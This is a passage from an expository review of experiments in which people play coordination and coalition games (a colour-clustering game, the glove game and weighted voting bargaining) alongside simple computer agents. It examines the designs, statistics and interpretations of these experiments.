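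Takko and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour: people used requests to build their own cluster and acceptances to help other colours build theirs. This makes sense given the scoring. A red player in a cluster of 7 has no need to move, but can let a green player through without losing anything and may bring green closer to a cluster of 9, which would earn red 4 points. The division also appeared in set-up A, so people did not need agents to prompt it. It came from the new reward, but why people accepted even more requests in the mixed games still needs explaining.

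One explanation is that people adapted to the agents. Takko and colleagues note that people's activity moved towards that of the simulated agents, and the thesis also reports that the agents changed human behaviour. If the agents' moves kept other colours' clusters small, people had more reason to give up their places to help, because they could not otherwise collect the last 8 points. Takko and colleagues describe this kind of help, with players sending more requests to another colour's players when that colour was stuck.

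But people could also have accepted more swaps without becoming bolder. The ratio adjusts for a player's own cluster size but not for who is asking. A request from an isolated player whose colour needs one more member is worth accepting more often than a request from someone who is already well placed. If agents made more of these worthwhile requests, the ratio would rise even if people's standards stayed the same. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to compare people's responses to similar requests in the all-human and mixed games.

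There is little data for that. People received 549 requests, which is about 18 for each combination of set-up and cluster size if spread evenly over the three set-ups and ten sizes. With 18 independent decisions and an acceptance rate near a half, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 17. Only differences of about 33 percentage points or more would be clear at any one size. The requests were actually spread less evenly, and hardly anyone in set-up B was ever in a cluster of 8.

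A further measure concerns the choice of partner. For a player who sends a request to neighbour *j* or accepts one from *j*, Takko and colleagues calculate

$$U_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j,$$

the average cluster size of the nearby players of *j*'s colour minus *j*'s own cluster size, both as fractions of ten. If a red player sees one green neighbour in a cluster of 2 and another in a cluster of 8, asking the former scores +0.3 and asking the latter scores −0.3. A positive score means that the swap would probably help the neighbour. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.

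Takko and colleagues call this measure "rationality". That made sense in 2017, when any colour's progress raised everyone's reward. Under the new points, it measures help to the neighbour, which may not help the person giving it. A red player who moves an isolated green player next to a green cluster of 7 scores +0.3 on this measure, the same as for moving a green player from a pair to a cluster of 8. If the moves succeed, the second brings green to 9 and earns the red player 4 points, while the first earns nothing.

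People varied widely on this score, and a few had negative averages for both requests and acceptances. Takko and colleagues think these players were not necessarily irrational, because the score reflects only what is visible at the moment of choice. People may also work out something from the shape of the network or, unlike the agents, remember where others were a few rounds earlier.

### Spreading the agents out or keeping them together

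Set-ups B and C had the same numbers of people and agents, and differed only in how the researchers divided them among the colours. Takko and colleagues give two reasons why B might have done worse. Agents interacted with each other more in B, and C had a colour made up entirely of people, who could control their own cluster.

Players can only swap with someone of another colour, so the number of possible pairings follows from the composition. There are 300 pairs of players with different colours in a 30-player game:

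| Pairs of players of different colours | Set-up B | Set-up C |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 75 | 50 |
| Two people | 75 | 50 |
| One person and one agent | 150 | 200 |

B has more potential swaps between agents, as the explanation requires, but also more between people. C has more potential swaps between a person and an agent, which the person can refuse. C should do better than B if agents caused trouble mainly by agreeing to swaps with each other, since it has fewer such pairs, and worse if they caused trouble by clashing with people's strategy.

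The other explanation concerns what happens within a colour. Five agents in a colour of ten can break up a cluster that the five people want to keep, and in B this could happen to every colour. In C, it could not happen to the all-human colour, since none of its members would leave a cluster of 9 because of a formula from a different game. That colour could therefore secure its 12 points and then concentrate on helping the others.

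If control within a colour matters, C's human colour should have reached 9 sooner than its mixed colour, and the mixed colour sooner than the agent colour. If the number of swaps between agents matters, the human colour need not have had much of a lead over the mixed one. An average over all three colours cannot distinguish the two accounts.

A simpler possibility is that the 15 people who played C happened to be better at the game than the 15 who played B. Only one set of people played each composition, so the games cannot rule that out, and Takko and colleagues are right to call the result a hint.

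### Everyone played the all-human games first

Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between individuals, but it requires extra assumptions, which List (2025) sets out in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*. One is temporal stability, meaning the results must not change merely because time passes, as they would if people learned the game or got tired. Another is causal transience, meaning the effect of one condition must not carry over into the next.

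Carry-over can be large. List describes an experiment by Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman who lied about a fault. Of those who saw only a version where the repair cost $250, 36% called the lie very unfair. Only 18% said the same of the $250 lie when they also saw a version where the repair cost $1,000.

The volunteers in the cluster game had already played four games with people before they played with an agent. Learning should have improved their scores in later games, so it cannot explain why the mixed groups scored fewer points, and adding agents may have lowered scores by more than the results show. Fatigue, however, could have contributed to the lower scores, because the mixed games came last. Takko and colleagues decided against a longer session because tired players might decide differently.

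The change in how often people accepted swaps is harder to attribute to the agents, because learning would produce the same change. A player who has finished four games under the new rules has had time to discover that they lose nothing by leaving a cluster of 7 or 10. That player would accept more swaps in the fifth game whether the other players were people or agents. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant learning across the nine games in 2017, but those games had no thresholds to discover.

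Carry-over might also have hurt the mixed groups. People who had just won four games in a row with human partners had good reason to keep playing the same way, and nobody told them that half the players had changed. Concealing the change had a benefit here too, because participants could respond only to what the other players did. List points out that carry-over is worst when participants notice that the experimenter has changed something, because they may then respond to being tested.

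Reversing the order for some groups would have settled much of this. With 30 volunteers, the researchers could have started with two mixed games of 15 people each, then brought everyone together for the all-human games. A second session in that order would show whether acceptances rise whenever agents are present or just with practice. List recommends varying the order so that researchers can measure the effect of time and remove it.

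In a newer study, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) avoid the problem by using different people for each condition. They recruited 12 all-human groups and 24 mixed groups for a game in which players gain by choosing the less crowded of two roads. In a preregistered analysis, they found that the imbalance between the roads grew with the share of agents.

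### Does the result support giving people more control?

Based on these games, Takko and colleagues suggest that giving humans more control in mixed groups could improve overall performance, citing set-up C as their example. But none of the set-ups varied how much control a person had. Every player, human or agent, could make the same moves, and B and C differed only in how people were distributed among the colours.

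The experiment therefore shows that scores were lower with particular agents, which had been fitted to one reward and placed in a game with another. One possible response is to give people more control. Another is to keep the division of control as it is and fit the agents to the new points, so that they stop leaving clusters of 6 and 9. Takko and colleagues also suggest better agents that remember earlier positions and can estimate what lies beyond their neighbours. A direct test of the advice would compare scores in games where people can veto the agents' swaps with scores in games where the same agents have the new points built into their rule.

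Later accounts have stated the result more firmly than Takko and colleagues did. In *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on groups of people and machines, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) write that bots trained on human behaviour "process information less efficiently and adapt slower", and that this caused the mixed groups to do worse than either people or bots alone. Takko and colleagues say only that people's better information processing and adaptation could be the reason. Their agents did not adapt at all, since their coefficients stayed fixed, and no set-up included an adaptive agent for comparison. The agents' poor fit with the new reward would explain the same scores even if people and agents processed information equally efficiently.

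All 15 agents also followed the same rule, which averaged the behaviour of people who had differed from one another. Skaggs and Crandall (2025), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, tested how such averaging affects a group. In each round of their game, players divide tokens between keeping them, giving them to others and attacking others. Alliances form and dissolve as players try to become popular. Skaggs and Crandall built one kind of agent that returned the treatment it received and another that formed and joined groups. They fitted each kind twice, once to people's average behaviour and once to the range of strategies people used.

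Fitting the range produced more human-like groups for both kinds of agent. On a combined measure, the distance from real human games fell from 9.2 to 3.4 for the group-forming agents and from 11.6 to 7.7 for the reciprocating agents. In a small follow-up, eight experienced players could not tell the best of these agents from humans. They identified the other players correctly 56.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% expected from guessing.

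An agent that copies people more faithfully is not necessarily a better partner, though. The agents fitted to the average gave away most of their tokens and seldom attacked, and groups of these agents were more popular on average and more equal than human groups. In the cluster game, giving each agent a different person's habits would make a mixed group behave more like 30 people playing in 2017. It would do nothing about the thresholds, because none of those people had ever played with agents.

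Agents that help other colours might also be more useful under a different reward. Takko and colleagues suggest that if players gained little or nothing from another colour's success, people would have less reason to give up their places, and cooperative agents could then improve the group's overall result. In the 2018 games, people already gave this help themselves because 8 of their 20 points depended on it.

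## One person among computer agents in the glove game

In the mixed cluster games, fifteen people and fifteen agents all affected one another, which made it hard to tell who was responsible for a result. Collins and colleagues, at Old Dominion University in Virginia, used a simpler group of one person and up to six agents. They knew the rule the agents followed and could work out beforehand which groupings were stable. They also told participants that every other player was a computer agent trying to maximise its own payoff.

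### Seven coalitions and one stable outcome

Players in the glove game start with some left-hand gloves and some right-hand gloves. A coalition pools its gloves, sells each complete pair for a dollar and divides the money equally, however many gloves each member brought. If the members of coalition *S* have *L* left gloves and *R* right gloves between them, each member earns

$$u(S) = \frac{\min(L, R)}{|S|}.$$

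The equal split makes this a hedonic game, because payoffs depend only on who joins whom.

Collins and colleagues illustrate the rules with three players. X has 1 left glove and 2 right gloves, Y has 5 left gloves, and Z has 5 right gloves. They can form seven coalitions:

| Coalition | Left gloves | Right gloves | Pairs | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
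| Z | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| X, Y | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X, Z | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y, Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| X, Y, Z | 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Y and Z earn 2.5 each as a pair, more than either can get in any other coalition, so they will leave any grouping that separates them or adds X to their coalition. X would earn 2 instead of 1 by joining them, but would bring only one extra pair and take a third of the money. The only grouping in the core is therefore Y with Z, and X alone. If players could negotiate their shares, X could join for a payoff of 1 and leave Y and Z with the 5 they already had, but the equal split rules this out.

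### How the agents look for partners

The agents use an algorithm called ABMSCORE, which Vernon-Bido and Collins (2021), in *Finding Core Members of Cooperative Games Using Agent-Based Modeling*, describe and test. Each round, it makes six kinds of proposal, choosing the players and coalitions at random:

- **Join:** two coalitions merge.
- **Exit:** a coalition expels one member.
- **Pair:** two players leave their coalitions and form a pair.
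- **Defect:** one player moves to another existing coalition.
- **Split:** a coalition divides in two.
- **Return:** one player leaves to be alone.

A new coalition forms only if every member would earn more than they do now. A split requires only that the members of one of the two parts gain. Players who are left behind or expelled have no say, even if their payoff falls. The agents do not learn or look ahead.

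Suppose X, Y and Z all start alone. If the algorithm proposes pairing X with Y, X refuses because its payoff would stay at 1. X also refuses to pair with Z, because its payoff would fall to 0.5. When the algorithm proposes pairing Y with Z, both accept. They then turn down any merger with X because that would cut their payoffs from 2.5 to 2, and nothing changes after that.

In each round of the experiment, the person first proposed a coalition with any set of agents or made no proposal. The agents then made their six proposals, and the person could refuse any that included him or her. The person also decided when to end the game, by pressing a "Finish" button.

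These rules let a person playing X propose a coalition of all three players at the start, which the algorithm could never do because it brings together at most two existing coalitions at a time. Y and Z would accept, because 2 is better than nothing. The group of three is unstable, since Y and Z would gain by dropping X. But if the person pressed "Finish" before the algorithm happened to propose dropping X, X would keep 2, twice its payoff in the core.

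### Most decisions matched the agents' rule

The 2020 experiment had 31 volunteers. An earlier online version had failed to produce useful results, partly because some people did not understand the game without help. This time, an instructor took each volunteer through five training games before the two main games, which had seven players each.

Collins and colleagues compared each decision in the main games with what an agent would have done in the same position, by checking whether the decision would raise the person's own payoff. Of 297 decisions, 239 matched (80%). The 13 people who played board games at least sometimes matched on 72 of 80 decisions (90%), while the 18 who seldom or never played matched on 167 of 217 (77%).

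The researchers report a *p*-value of 0.01 for this difference, but their test treats all the decisions as independent, although each person made nearly ten on average. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, the 297 decisions would carry about as much information as 160 independent ones, and the *p*-value would rise to about 0.07. The board-game players made only about 6 decisions each, compared with 12 for the others, so a few persistent people could have strongly affected the 77%. Collins and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe their results as only an indication.

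Matching is also a lenient standard, because a proposal that would raise the person's own payoff counts as a match even if the other players are certain to refuse it. The comparison covered only proposals and replies, not the decision to stop playing.

### Where the games ended

Collins and Etemadidavan (2021), in *Interactive Agent-Based Simulation for Experimentation*, examined the final groupings in the same 62 games. They looked only at the person's own coalition because a person has little control over what the other players do among themselves. They counted a game as a success if that coalition belonged to a grouping in the core, and 42% of games met this standard.

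Collins and Etemadidavan (2022), in *Humans and the core partition*, then analysed the two games separately. The person was always player A, and the players had these gloves:

| Player | First game: left, right | Second game: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| A (the person) | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |
| B | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |
| C | 4, 0 | 1, 3 |
| D | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| E | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| F | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| G | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |

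The first game has only one stable grouping. E and G can make five pairs of gloves and earn 2.5 each, more than any other coalition offers them. Of the remaining players, A, C, D and F can make seven pairs and earn 1.75 each, which leaves B alone with 1. Seven of the 31 people ended up in this coalition of four. Another 16 settled for a two-player coalition with B and 4 for one with D, where they earned 1.5. B was an obvious choice, because A's and B's gloves match with none left over and B was the next player on the screen.

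The second game has four stable groupings. A earns 2 in a coalition with B and C, or 1.5 with F, with G, or with C, F and G. Nineteen people finished in one of these coalitions, 6 in the one that paid 2 and 13 in a pair with F or G.

Nine others earned 1.75 each by forming a coalition with B, D and either F or G. These games count as failures because B and D could leave and earn 2 each, but the nine people earned more than 13 of the 19 who succeeded. They kept an unstable group together by ending the game, as X could in the three-player example. The algorithm's pair proposal selects B and D only once in 21 rounds on average. A split could also separate them from the others, but someone who stopped soon after forming the group had a good chance of keeping the 1.75. Collins and Etemadidavan suspect that some people exploited the agents' slowness in this way, though it was not clear whether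 participants knew the group was unstable. Each person played only with agents, so the experiment can't show whether people would have treated human partners differently.

The 2021 paper reports that people earned at least the core payoff in about 60% of games. In the first game, only 7 of 31 people earned the required 1.75, but in the second, 30 of 31 earned at least 1.5, which was A's lowest payoff in any of the four stable groupings.

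The other players had often not settled when the person stopped, and the grouping as a whole was in the core in only 4 of the first games and 6 of the second. Of ten participants interviewed afterwards, seven said their main goal was to increase their score, and only one wanted to be in a stable coalition. Nine were satisfied with what they had earned.

Experience made little difference to whether people reached a core coalition. Those who knew some game theory reached one in 7 of 16 games, and the others in 19 of 46. Board-game experience had no significant effect either, so the people whose decisions matched the agents' more often were not clearly better at reaching the core.

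### Good steps that lead to the wrong group

The matching test checks one decision at a time, but whether an outcome is in the core depends on which alternatives exist. In the first game, a person who proposes a pair with B raises both payoffs from 1 to 1.5. This counts as a match because an agent could have made the same move. If the person then presses "Finish", the game ends outside the core even though every recorded decision matched.

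Continuing to play could have led to a coalition of four. If C, D and F form a coalition, they earn 1.67 each, and A can then leave B and join them, which raises all four payoffs to 1.75. One participant was one move away from joining such a coalition. D left their pair to join C and F, and all three would have accepted the person as a fourth member, but the person gave up in the next round and finished with 1.

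Stopping early is not the only way to miss the core, because agents can follow their rule indefinitely and still get stuck. Suppose the first game goes like this:

1. E and G form a pair and earn 2.5 each.
2. C and F form a pair and earn 1.5 each.
3. B joins C and F, and all three earn 1.67.
4. A and D form a pair and earn 1.5 each.

Every move must benefit everyone who takes part in it. A, C, D and F would now all gain by forming the stable coalition, but C and F would have to leave B together and join A and D in one move. The algorithm can only merge whole coalitions or move one player, and every such move here would leave somebody no better off, so the agents stay where they are permanently. A person playing A could end the deadlock by proposing a coalition with C, D and F, which all three would accept.

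The second game has no such trap. If B and D both earn less than 2, they gain by pairing up, so the agents cannot settle until B is with D or with A and C. In either case, the remaining players can reach a stable arrangement one move at a time. Agents that play long enough will therefore always reach the core in the second game, but not always in the first.

People did better in the second game. Of the 22 who found a core coalition in only one game, 17 did so in the second. The 2022 paper gives a *p*-value of 0.004 for the difference, although an exact two-sided test on these numbers gives 0.017. Collins and Etemadidavan suggest that people had more solutions to find in the second game and may have benefited from practice, since everyone played the games in the same order. The agents' rule may also have contributed, because B, C and F could lock themselves into a coalition in the first game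 while the person was still looking for partners.

### Are people worse at this than agents?

Vernon-Bido and Collins ran the algorithm without people on 70 randomly generated games with three to nine players, 50 times each. The agents reached the core in 3,363 of the 3,500 runs (96%), including all 500 runs with seven players. The 42% figure comes from a very different test, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect a human failure.

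The agents had 100,000 steps in each run, while people made fewer than five recorded decisions per game on average. The agents' success was judged on the whole grouping, which should have made their task harder, but they also had more stable groupings to find. The ten random seven-player games had 174 in total, about 17 each, compared with one and four in the games people played. The agents were less reliable with eight players, where 122 of 500 runs ended outside the core. In the example Vernon-Bido and Collins examine, three players would all have gained by joining together but were in three different coalitions, so no single proposal could unite them.

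Grigoryan, Etemadidavan and Collins (2022) made a closer comparison in *Computerized agents versus human agents in finding core coalition in glove games*. They made the agent-only games as similar as possible to the games in which a person had replaced one agent, and found that agents and people reached the ideal coalition at similar rates. This suggests that much of people's failure to reach the core probably comes from the search process and the length of the game, not from human error alone.

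The human rate is imprecise, however. Even if all 62 games were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. People and agents could also have similar rates for different reasons. An agent misses the core when the right proposal has not come up or when it gets stuck. A person may miss it by quickly accepting 1.5 or by holding on to an unstable 1.75. People can also propose coalitions that the agents cannot, which may make up for some of the games they end too soon.

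To separate these causes, researchers could let the agent in A's place propose any coalition, as a person can, and have it stop after the same number of rounds as a person did. If the agent then reached the core more often, the difference would come from how people choose partners. Researchers could also require people to play a minimum number of rounds, but Collins and Etemadidavan point out in the 2022 paper that this would force people to continue after they felt they had finished.

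The results also suggest that the algorithm's two purposes may conflict. Vernon-Bido and Collins designed it to find the core, while Grigoryan and colleagues present it as a model of how people form groups. If people stop once their payoff seems good enough, making the algorithm better at finding the core will make it a worse model of human behaviour. Collins and Etemadidavan accept this in the 2022 paper and suggest that agents representing people should perhaps settle for a satisfactory coalition instead of searching for the best one.

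## Bargaining agents that predict which coalitions people will join

The agents in the glove game picked proposals at random, without modelling the person they were playing with, and the equal split left nothing to bargain over. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel studied a game in which the proposer also decides how much each member gets. *How to Form Winning Coalitions in Mixed Human-Computer Settings* (Mash, Gal and colleagues, 2017) tested an agent that used recorded games to estimate which offers people would accept, then made the offer with the highest expected return. *Human-computer Coalition Formation in Weighted Voting Games* (Mash, Fairstein and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger test with several kinds of agent.

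### Why weight is not power

Both papers use a weighted voting game, where a coalition needs enough combined weight to win. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual example of a parliament, where parties hold different numbers of seats and a government needs at least half of the total. Weight can be a poor guide to power in such games. If three parties have 50, 50 and 20 seats and a government needs 60, any two can govern together but none can govern alone, so the smallest party is as powerful as the others.

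Power indices quantify this idea. For example, if three players have weights 8, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 10, the winning coalitions are players 1 and 2, players 1 and 3, and all three together.

The Banzhaf index of player *i* is the share of coalitions of the other players that lose without *i* and win with *i*. If *v*(*S*) is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one, then

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

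Player 1 could join four coalitions of the others: nobody, player 2, player 3, or both. Joining creates a win in every case except the first, so player 1's index is 3/4. Player 2 creates a win only by joining player 1 alone, because players 1 and 3 already win without player 2. Player 2's index is therefore 1/4, and player 3's is the same by the same reasoning.

The Shapley–Shubik index measures a player's power as the chance that their arrival completes a winning coalition when players arrive one at a time in random order. Player 1 does this in the four of six possible orders in which another player arrives first. Player 2 does it only in the order 1, 2, 3, and player 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2.

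The Deegan–Packel index counts only minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left. It treats each coalition as equally likely and divides the prize equally among its members. In this game, the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Player 1 gets half the prize in both, and players 2 and 3 each get half in one.

Mash and colleagues adapted this last index to their game, where proposers must belong to the coalitions they propose. For a proposer *p*, the extended Deegan–Packel index considers every winning coalition that contains *p* and has no other member it could do without. Calling this set *W*ₚ, and dividing the prize *r* in proportion to weight, gives

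$$\text{EDP}_{i,p}=\frac{1}{|W_p|}\sum_{S\in W_p,\ i\in S}\frac{r\,w_i}{w(S)}.$$

If player 2 proposes, the only such coalition is players 1 and 2, with a combined weight of 10.

| Index | Player 1 (weight 8) | Player 2 (weight 2) | Player 3 (weight 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Extended, player 2 proposing | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

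The three standard indices give players 2 and 3 equal power despite their different weights, but the extended index gives player 2 a fifth of the prize as proposer and would give player 3 three elevenths (27%) in the same role. The extended index therefore measures a mixture of power and visible weight, which may suit a model of how people behave. In *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) gave five players equal power but different weights. The weights affected bargaining at first, but the effect shrank or disappeared as players gained experience.

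### From predicted acceptance to an offer

The game has five players with weights between 1 and 9. A coalition wins a prize of 100 points if its members' weights total at least 10. The software picks a proposer at random, and the proposer names a winning coalition and a split of the prize. Every other member of the coalition must accept. If anyone refuses, the software picks a new proposer. The game ends without a payout if the third proposal fails, but players do not know about this limit.

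The researchers recorded 180 games and 343 proposals by 111 software engineering students, and used logistic regression to estimate the chance that a person would accept an offer. The 2017 model used the power of the proposer and the responder, the share each would receive, and the ratio of the responder's relative share to their relative power. Suppose player 2 in the three-player example offers 70 to player 1 and keeps 30. Player 1 would get 7/3 as much as player 2 but has four times the power by the extended index, so the ratio is 7/12. A ratio below 1 means that the responder is getting less than their relative power would suggest.

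Mash and colleagues measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen refused one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The extended index scored 0.71, compared with 0.68 for Shapley–Shubik, 0.67 for Deegan–Packel and 0.65 for Banzhaf.

This lead almost vanished in the 2020 paper, where the scores ranged only from 0.715 to 0.721 and varied by about 0.09 between subsets of the data. The 2020 model included the players' weights as separate inputs. The extended index may have done better in 2017 because it was the only one that contained information about weight beyond its effect on power. The later results give little reason to prefer one index over another for predicting people's answers.

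To make an offer, the agent considers every split in steps of five points and picks the one that maximises

$$x_p\prod_{i\in S,\ i\neq p}\Pr(i\text{ accepts}),$$

where *x*ₚ is its own share. Suppose the agent needs two partners. If it keeps 50 points and offers each of them 25, and each accepts with probability 0.9, its expected revenue is 50 × 0.81 = 40.5. If it keeps 60 and the probability falls to 0.75, expected revenue drops to 60 × 0.5625 = 33.75, so the smaller demand is better. The steps of five also helped the agent blend in, since over 95% of the shares that people proposed were multiples of five.

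Under this rule, the best coalition never includes an unnecessary member. If it did, the agent could drop that person and give their share to another partner. The agent would keep the same share, the partner would be more likely to accept, and one fewer person could refuse. The proof assumes that people care only about their own share and the proposer's, and that they decide independently. It would fail if some people refused offers because a fellow player was getting nothing.

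### Where the extra points came from

The 2017 test had 32 new participants, who played 120 games in groups of either five people or four people plus the agent. The agent made 32 of the 163 proposals.

| Result for proposers | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean revenue, counting failed proposals as 0 | 43.78 | 27.26 |
| Proposed coalitions that formed | 79% | 70% |
| Individual responders who accepted | 86% | 85% |

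Individuals accepted proposals from people and from the agent at the same rate, but the agent formed more coalitions because it asked fewer partners. In the 2020 data, human proposers asked an average of 2.4 partners and the agent asked 1.8. If each partner accepts independently at the rates in the table, proposals of these sizes would succeed 69% of the time for people and 77% for the agent, close to the observed figures.

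The difference of 9 percentage points in how often coalitions formed is uncertain, because the agent made only 32 proposals and the standard error is about 8 points. The 2017 paper reports all its results as significant, but the larger 2020 test found no significant difference between people and this agent on this measure. The agent's revenue was again higher in 2020, when it made 84 proposals.

The agent earned more mostly because it kept more points when a coalition formed. Dividing revenue by the success rate shows that it kept about 55 points per coalition, while human proposers kept about 39. If the agent had succeeded only 70% of the time, it would still have earned about 39 points per proposal, enough to preserve roughly 70% of its advantage.

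The agent achieved this by keeping the points that a human proposer would have given to an additional member. It offered each partner about as much as people did. The agent left about 45 points for 1.8 partners, or 25 each, and people left about 61 points for 2.4 partners, or 26 each. The comparison is rough because it combines shares from 2017 with coalition sizes from 2020, but it explains why people accepted both kinds of offer equally often.

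The agent bargained better for itself than people did, but it added almost no value for the group as a whole. Based on the reported rates, about 117 of the 120 games ended in an agreement, so nearly every group eventually divided its 100 points. Delay carried no penalty, and a failed proposal usually just passed the decision to someone else. On average, the other four players received 35 points from a proposal by the agent and 43 from a proposal by a person, again counting failures as 0.

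An agent can help others more easily when a good deal increases the total payoff. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. When some players let a language model trade for them, players without that help gained 21.6% more from trading, because the model made better offers. Deals in the voting game can't increase the total payoff, since every winning coalition earns the same 100 points.

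### Which human habits were mistakes?

Mash and colleagues attribute people's lower revenue to three patterns in how they played. One is that 41% of human offers didn't match the responders' power, for instance because a stronger responder would get less than a weaker one, and people refused most of these offers. In one game with weights 6, 2, 2, 2 and 1, the player with weight 1 proposed shares of 15, 15, 20, 20 and 30. The player with weight 6 has a veto, because the others' weights add up to only 7, but would have received no more than anyone else. The proposer asked for the largest share but had no voting power, because the other weights are all even and one extra unit can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The proposer's only advantage was the right to propose, which isn't part of the standard indices.

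People misjudged power less often in *Threshold Task Games* (Gal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), in which 104 students could choose between several tasks and make a proposal whenever no other was pending. Only 11.7% of 1,824 offers were out of line with the players' weights. People refused 63.8% of these offers and 32.6% of the rest. Free exchange of proposals may have helped players learn what others would accept. Gal and colleagues also allowed equal shares for players with unequal weights, which the 2017 study counted as out of line. The 2020 paper words its definition more loosely but still reports 41%, so it is unclear how much this difference matters.

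The second pattern is that people proposed oversized coalitions, including someone the coalition didn't need in 23% of cases. They proposed coalitions of four or five players 35% of the time, compared with 13% for the agent, which never included all five. This is a mistake if the proposer wants only points, but reasonable if the proposer dislikes leaving others with nothing. We can't tell from the experiment which motive people had.

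People also asked for less than they could have got. With weights 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, the agent played as one of the players with weight 4, offered 25 points each to two players with weight 3, and kept 50. People always accepted this offer. Human proposers who chose the same coalition kept only 35 points on average. Others chose the second player with weight 4 in place of one of the players with weight 3. That player tended to receive a larger share, and only 75% of those coalitions formed.

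Proposers can have good reasons to make modest demands. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), Agranov, Ali and colleagues had three players divide a prize by majority vote in games of one to three rounds. Theory predicts that the first proposer will find a weak partner and keep most of the prize. Among offers by Caltech students to a single weak partner, the share of equal splits rose from 9% in one-round games to 62% in three-round games. Voters in the longer games had begun to resist unequal offers, so the equal splits were close to optimal. In the voting game, by contrast, the agent's results show that people would have accepted larger demands, at least from a proposer who chose a small coalition.

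The third pattern, refusing small shares, is the hardest to call a mistake. People turned down 35% of offers of 20 points or less. Mash and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and a refusal leaves both with nothing. But a refusal in the voting game usually leads to another proposal. Five players share 100 points, so the average player can expect about 20 if the game continues. Someone who refuses 15 points may expect a better offer.

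The agent accepted any share of at least 5 points. Its average share as a responder in 2017 was 34.7 points, compared with 27.9 for people, and the paper attributes the difference to the agent's willingness to accept small offers. However, the average covers only coalitions that formed, and accepting small offers should lower such an average. The agent's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the weights it happened to receive.

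In all-human games, the success rate fell from 73% in the first round to 69% in the second and 57% in the third. Mash and colleagues suggest that responders expected offers to become more generous. Selection would produce the same decline, because a group reaches the third round only if its members have already refused two offers.

### What happens without a model of people

The 2020 paper also uses backward induction, which starts with the last round, to work out how perfectly rational players would play. In that round, a refusal leaves everyone with nothing, so responders accept any positive amount and the proposer keeps practically all 100 points. Each player is equally likely to be that proposer, so in the second-last round of a three-player game, everyone expects 33.3 points from waiting and rejects any smaller offer.

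With weights 8, 2 and 3 and four rounds, repeating this step gives the following values:

| Round | Least that player 1 accepts | Least that player 2 or 3 accepts | Player 1 keeps as proposer | Player 2 or 3 keeps as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7 | 23.1 | 76.9 | 46.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 27.8 | 72.2 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The 27.8 is the payoff player 2 can expect, in round 2, from going on to round 3. With probability 1/3, player 2 will propose and keep 66.7. With probability 1/3, player 1 will propose and choose player 2 half the time, in which case player 2 gets 33.3. If player 3 proposes, player 2 gets nothing. The expected payoff is 22.2 + 5.6 = 27.8.

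Player 1's veto brings no extra benefit in round 3, but its value grows with each round added before that. Each added round reduces the expected payoff of players 2 and 3 by a sixth. In a very long game with no penalty for delay, player 1 would get nearly everything, which is also the only division in the core.

Mash and colleagues then had an agent play this strategy in five-player games. They recruited 20 students and told them there would be three rounds. The agent made 28 proposals, and 21% of its coalitions formed, compared with 67% for human proposers. Its mean revenue was 10.71, compared with 22.19 for the human proposers. None of its coalitions formed after the first round. In the third round it asked for 90 points on average, which only perfectly rational responders would accept.

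In the first round, the equilibrium agent asked for 48 points on average, less than the 55 or so that the predictive agent kept in its successful coalitions, yet just 31% of these offers succeeded. The equilibrium agent's choice of partners and division of the remaining points evidently mattered, as well as the size of its own share, although the two tests had different participants and the equilibrium agent made few proposals.

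Assuming that responders are rational works much better when they are. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built agents for the chip-trading game. These agents also weight their own gain by the chance of acceptance, but they assume that others accept any profitable trade. Groups of only these agents captured 74–80% of the possible gains, even though their self-interested proposals often failed. Groups of people or of the language model GPT-4o captured 54–69%. No group mixed people and agents, so the study did not test how the same offers would fare with people.

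The main 2020 test, with 107 people and 594 games, compared three predictive agents that differed only in their power index. The researchers told participants that they might be playing with computer agents but not which players were agents, whereas Godazgar and colleagues labelled individual bargainers as AI. The agents using the extended and Shapley–Shubik indices earned more than human proposers, but the Banzhaf agent did not earn significantly more. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf agents formed fewer coalitions than people did.

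The three indices had predicted acceptance almost equally well, so the AUC was a poor guide to how well the agents would bargain. AUC measures only whether a model ranks offers correctly. The offer rule also needs accurate probabilities, even for offers that people rarely make, because it searches all possible splits for the most profitable one. If the model overestimates the chance that people will accept an unusual offer, the agent is likely to make that offer. Mash and colleagues suggest that the Banzhaf agent also had a limited range of offers because its index sorted players into weak and strong, with little in between.

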